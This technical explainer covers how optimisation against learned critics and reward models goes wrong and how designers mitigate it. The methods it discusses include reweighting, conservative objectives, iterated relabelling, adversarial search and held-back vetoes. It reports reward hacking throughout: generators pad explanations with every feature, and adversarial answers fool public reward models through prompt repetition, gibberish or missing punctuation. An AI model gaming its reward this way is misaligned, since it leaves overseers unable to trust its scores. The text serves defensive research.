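A designer who can't collect new labels can still change how much each old one counts. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, developed this idea for problems such as finding materials that superconduct at higher temperatures. A critic, which they call an oracle, predicts a design's properties. A search then moves step by step towards designs with high predictions. After each step, autofocusing retrains the critic on the original data, giving example xᵢ the weight

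wᵢ = P_now(xᵢ) / P_train(xᵢ)

where P_now is the probability of that example under the current search and P_train is its probability under the distribution of the training data. Examples that resemble the current candidates therefore count for more.

The cost is that the critic effectively learns from fewer examples. The effective sample size is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Suppose a critic has 1,000 labelled answers, of which 900 are short, 90 are medium and 10 are long. The current generator's answers are 20% short, 30% medium and 50% long. Reweighting the labelled answers to match the generator gives each long answer a weight of 0.50/0.01 = 50 and reduces the effective sample size to 38. Raising every weight to a power α between 0 and 1 is a compromise between no reweighting and full reweighting.

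| α | Weight of a short answer | Medium | Long | Share of total weight on long answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reweighting) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.27 | 2.19 | 3% | 938 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.83 | 7.07 | 11% | 435 |
| 1 (full reweighting) | 0.22 | 3.33 | 50 | 50% | 38 |

When the weights average 1, the effective sample size is the number of examples divided by the average of w². That average also limits how much selection can magnify a critic's errors. Reweighting 10,000 answers from the generator towards the winners of best-of-16 would leave an effective sample of about 1,200, or about 20 for best-of-1,000. If the data contain no examples of a new kind of proposal, reweighting can't help.

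Fannjiang and Listgarten tested autofocusing on simulated superconductors. Their gold judge was a model trained on 21,263 real materials, and the critic's training data imitated the 80% of materials with the lowest predicted critical temperatures. With α = 0.2, autofocusing raised both the median and the maximum true critical temperature of the critic's top-rated designs for all six search methods tested. With CbAS, a method that keeps the search near the training data, the median rose from 51.5 to 76.4 kelvins, and the share of these designs that beat the best training example rose from 0.11% to 3.78%.

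The critic did not always become more accurate as the designs improved. With one search method, the critic's typical error on that method's top designs grew from 7.4 to 12.7 kelvins, probably because the search had moved further from the data. With another, the error fell from about 27,000 kelvins to 9,500, which is still far too large.

Autofocusing is harder to apply to long text. If a new generator makes each word of a 500-word answer 2% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 20,000 times as likely, so a few examples can easily dominate the weights. Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest training a classifier to estimate the weights when computing them directly is impractical. That approach failed for three of the four safety classifiers in Leong's test, where old and new prompts were too easy to tell apart.

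### Conservative objective models

Another option without new labels is to find designs that the critic may overrate and train it to score them lower. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, do this throughout training:

1. Start from designs in the training data.
2. Change each one in 50 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the critic's score.
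3. Update the critic to predict the known labels, while lowering its scores for the altered designs and raising them for the originals.
4. Repeat with the updated critic.

If f(x) is the critic's score and y is the true label, the training loss is

½ · E_data[(f(x) − y)²] + α · (E_found[f(x)] − E_data[f(x)])

where "found" refers to the altered designs. The first part rewards accuracy on the data, and the second penalises high scores for whatever the optimiser finds. Trabucco and colleagues adjust α automatically so that the altered designs score, on average, at most a fixed margin above the originals. The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the region where the critic has learned to be cautious.

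With a large enough α, the critic's average score for the altered designs is provably no higher than their average true quality. The proof relies on strong assumptions about the neural network, and the critic can still overrate individual designs because the guarantee covers only the average. The method also lowers the altered designs' scores whether or not they are bad, so it can hold back real improvements. InferenceTimePessimism has a similar drawback, but it is applied during selection and leaves the critic unchanged.

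Trabucco and colleagues compared methods on seven design tasks, including proteins, DNA sequences, robot bodies and superconductors. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score was the true quality of the best one.

| Method | Normalised average over seven tasks |
|---|---|
| Conservative objective model | 0.985 |
| Gradient ascent on the mean of several critics | 0.852 |
| Gradient ascent on one ordinary critic | 0.750 |
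| CbAS | 0.699 |
| CbAS with autofocusing | 0.687 |

Autofocusing didn't help CbAS here. On superconductors, CbAS scored 0.42 with autofocusing and 0.50 without. The original result was the opposite, but that experiment used a different gold judge and measure of success. The conservative method's lead varied by task. It did about 1.3 times as well as the best earlier method at designing a controller for a hopping robot, but ordinary gradient ascent scored slightly higher on one DNA task.

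Scoring only the best of 128 designs suits a laboratory that can test them all. It is much less informative about a chatbot or robot that has to act on one proposal, because the other 127 designs could be terrible without affecting the score.

The benchmarks have weaknesses too. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, points out that simple gradient ascent does well on some tasks because the search space is small. The DNA task above has only 65,536 possible sequences. Other tasks, including superconductors, use a learned model as the gold judge, which a search could also exploit. The review adds that it is often unclear whether gains come from a better critic, a better search or chance. It describes measuring a critic's uncertainty as an unsolved problem for which ensembles are not enough.

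### Labelling the winners

New labels are more useful than either method, especially labels on the proposals most likely to be selected. With the critic that overrates one answer in a thousand, a designer who labels 1,000 random answers will find about one flawed answer, while one who labels the best-of-100 winners for 1,000 prompts will find about 95. The designer can add these labels to the old data, retrain the critic and repeat. The designer should also add a random sample of ordinary answers so that the critic remains accurate on them.

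Suppose retraining removes that flaw, but the new critic overrates a different set of answers, one in every 10,000. Best-of-100 will return a bad answer 1% of the time instead of 9.5%, and quality will peak at about 100 candidates instead of 31. Each round of retraining tends to leave rarer flaws, which take more candidates to find.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies this loop with a generator that trains against the critic. In each of four rounds, the current generator answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge chose the better answer to each. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter critic and optimised the generator against it.

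In the first round, true quality collapsed once the generator drifted more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, true quality stayed positive even at high drift in every version that restarted the generator from its original weights. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Training on the comparisons from every round worked best, though part of this advantage may come from having more data. Critics trained only on the latest comparisons also did much better than the first-round critic, even though they had no more data than it did, so labelling current outputs seems to help. Averaging the critics from different rounds was no better than using the newest one, at least for small critics.

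The generator also had to start over each round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's generator, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. A better critic may not fix a generator that has already learned to exploit the old critic, so earlier versions of the generator are worth saving.

Retraining can also happen continuously. In *Cooper* (2025), a generator trained against a fixed critic reached 58% accuracy on MATH500, then fell below 52% after about 120 steps, while its proxy score jumped to nearly the maximum. When the critic was updated alongside it, the generator finished at 58.05%. Stopping the first run before the collapse would have given about the same accuracy, so the main benefit of updating the critic was stability. *CoRe* (2026) does the same for video, refitting the critic on the generator's current samples.

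*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps the critic fixed and adds penalties to its scores. During training, a language model looks for suspicious patterns in answers the critic rewards and writes a rule against each one. A judge then checks new answers against the rules. The system drops rules that the generator no longer breaks, which saves computation but could let the generator return to an old pattern without penalty.

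Continuously updating the critic doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the generator and critic can settle into a form of hacking that is harder to detect. It also concludes that the critic still needs human preference data from outside the loop, because a model's own scores often fail to produce a reliable critic.

### Searching for high-scoring bad answers

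Waiting for ordinary selection to reveal a flaw can be slow. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate generator to find answers that the critic overrates. It earns a reward of

R₁ − λ · R₂

where R₁ is the target critic's score and R₂ is a second critic's score. The reward applies only if R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt. With λ around 10, the attacker looks mainly for answers that the second critic rates as terrible but the target still rates above average.

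The attack worked on three large public reward models. Human judges agreed that the model had scored the worse answer higher in 100% of tested pairs for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The flaws were crude. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to answers without punctuation.

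To fix such flaws, Bukharin and colleagues pair each adversarial answer with an ordinary one and label the ordinary answer as better. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new critic from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer works, but this shows only that the critic resists this particular attack.

Generators could then train for two to three times as many steps before quality declined. Their best quality improved only slightly, so the method mostly makes it less important to stop training at the right time. The process took three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to one another.

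The new critic was more robust, but its score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, was only slightly higher than the ordinary critic's (84.0% versus 83.3%).

No person checks the added labels, so the method relies on strong disagreement between critics as a sign of a bad answer. In a test with a gold judge, disagreement correlated with quality at −0.70 for adversarial answers but only −0.05 for ordinary ones, so it helps find extreme failures but is little use for ranking ordinary answers. The attack can't find flaws that both critics share, and it could mislabel a good answer that only the target critic rates highly. Checking a sample by hand would show how often it mislabels good answers.

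### Which errors training exploits

It is usually hard to tell which of a critic's errors a generator has exploited, because the gold judge makes errors too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute true quality exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter language model has to explain each decision by naming the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can work out exactly which features those are.

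The true score combines precision (the share of named features that are necessary) with recall (the share of necessary features that the explanation names). If three features are necessary and an explanation names them and five others, its recall is 100% but its precision is 37.5%, for a combined score of 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues made seven kinds of imperfect critic. Before training, they measured each one's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two test explanations, with ties counting as half. They also measured its signed gap, the average proxy score minus the average true score, which is positive for an optimistic critic and negative for a pessimistic one. The generator started with a true score of 0.731 and trained for 150 steps. Where a table cell has two scores, they come from two training runs.

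| Critic | What it checks | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Precision and recall | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Whether the explanation states the right decision | 0.50 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Whether the necessary features appear | 0.13 | 0.692 |
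| Noisy, 5% | Exact check that misreads 5% of features | 0.04 | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | Same, 15% | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | Same, 30% | 0.31 | 0.641 |
| Outdated | Exact check with one rule missing | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse | Exact check that can't tell some similar features apart | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model judge | Exact formula, but a language model reads the explanation | 0.09 | 0.865 |

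Neither the sufficiency critic nor the recall-only critic penalises unnecessary features, so the generator learned to exploit both by naming almost every feature. In one run with the sufficiency critic, the proxy score on new cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

The outcome-only critic failed for a different reason. Nearly every explanation already stated the right decision and got full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the generator nothing to learn from. Noise made learning less effective but gave the generator nothing to exploit. The outdated critic often scored explanations too low, but it ranked them in nearly the right order and did little harm.

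For the same selection error, optimistic critics did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. An optimistic critic can reward bad behaviour that the generator then learns, whereas a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good behaviour. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and models, optimistic critics again did more damage, but the damage was much smaller. The sufficiency critic lowered the final score by 0.02 to 0.10 relative to exact training, compared with 0.22 originally. They could not explain the difference. One model was barely affected until it had more initial training, which suggests that a generator needs some skill to exploit a critic.

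Selection error was informative here even though average accuracy is usually a poor guide to behaviour under selection. This is probably because the test set deliberately included explanations that named too many features. Random pairs from the original generator might have contained few such explanations. A designer using this audit therefore has to guess which tricks a generator might learn, or find them with an adversarial search. The evidence also comes from one narrow task and small models.

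### Reusing the training critic as a veto

After training a generator against a critic, a developer might want to use the same critic to block bad answers at run time. Even if the critic performed well in earlier tests, it now accepts a larger share of the generator's bad answers, because the generator has learned to avoid the ones the critic rejects.

Suppose 20% of a generator's answers are bad, and the critic accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. Training then makes every rejected answer ten times rarer relative to the accepted ones. In a worse case, the generator also learns to exploit the critic, and accepted bad answers become five times as common relative to accepted good ones. In the last column, a second critic replaces the first. It has the same error rates the first had originally, but it played no part in training and its errors are independent of the first critic's.

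| Generator | Bad answers without a veto | Bad answers the training critic accepts | Bad answers left after its veto | Bad answers left after an independent critic's veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| After training | 5.0% | 53% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| After training that exploits the critic | 14% | 85% | 12% | 1.8% |

In the second row, the critic's false acceptance rate rises from 10% to 53% although the critic hasn't changed. Training followed by the veto leaves the same share of bad answers as the veto alone, because both remove the same mistakes. The system still takes less compute to run after training, since the veto rejects fewer answers. In the last row, the veto removes very little, so a high pass rate would be falsely reassuring.

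A critic may also suit one job better than the other. In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues find that models scoring each step are often better at choosing among finished solutions, but training against them can lead to severe reward hacking. A developer with two critics should therefore test each in both roles before deciding which to hold back.

### What a held-back critic can add

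Some evidence suggests that a held-back critic would catch different mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues tested the answers that fooled one reward model on the others. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly, and attacks didn't transfer between the Nemotron models. But these results overstate how independent the critics are, because the attacker searched for answers that a second critic scored low. For two of the three targets, that second critic was the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model.

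Ordinary training does not reward finding answers on which critics disagree, and it may well exploit flaws that they share. If the second critic in the table accepted half of the bad answers that fooled the first, about 7% of the answers left in the last row would be bad instead of 1.8%. As with ensembles, measuring how many errors the critics share requires labels from a gold judge.

A held-back critic also loses its independence if developers use it to make choices during training. Using the critic's scores to pick the best of 50 saved versions of a generator is a form of best-of-50 selection, so it favours versions that the critic overrates. Repeatedly adjusting the training until the generator passes has a similar effect. If developers need a score for such choices, they should use a third critic or fresh gold labels.

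A critic held out of the generator's training can still become outdated when the generator changes. Developers can retrain it on labelled answers from the new generator, as long as they keep its scores out of that generator's training. They should then measure its false acceptance rate on bad answers that the critic used in training accepted, since those are the ones it is meant to catch.
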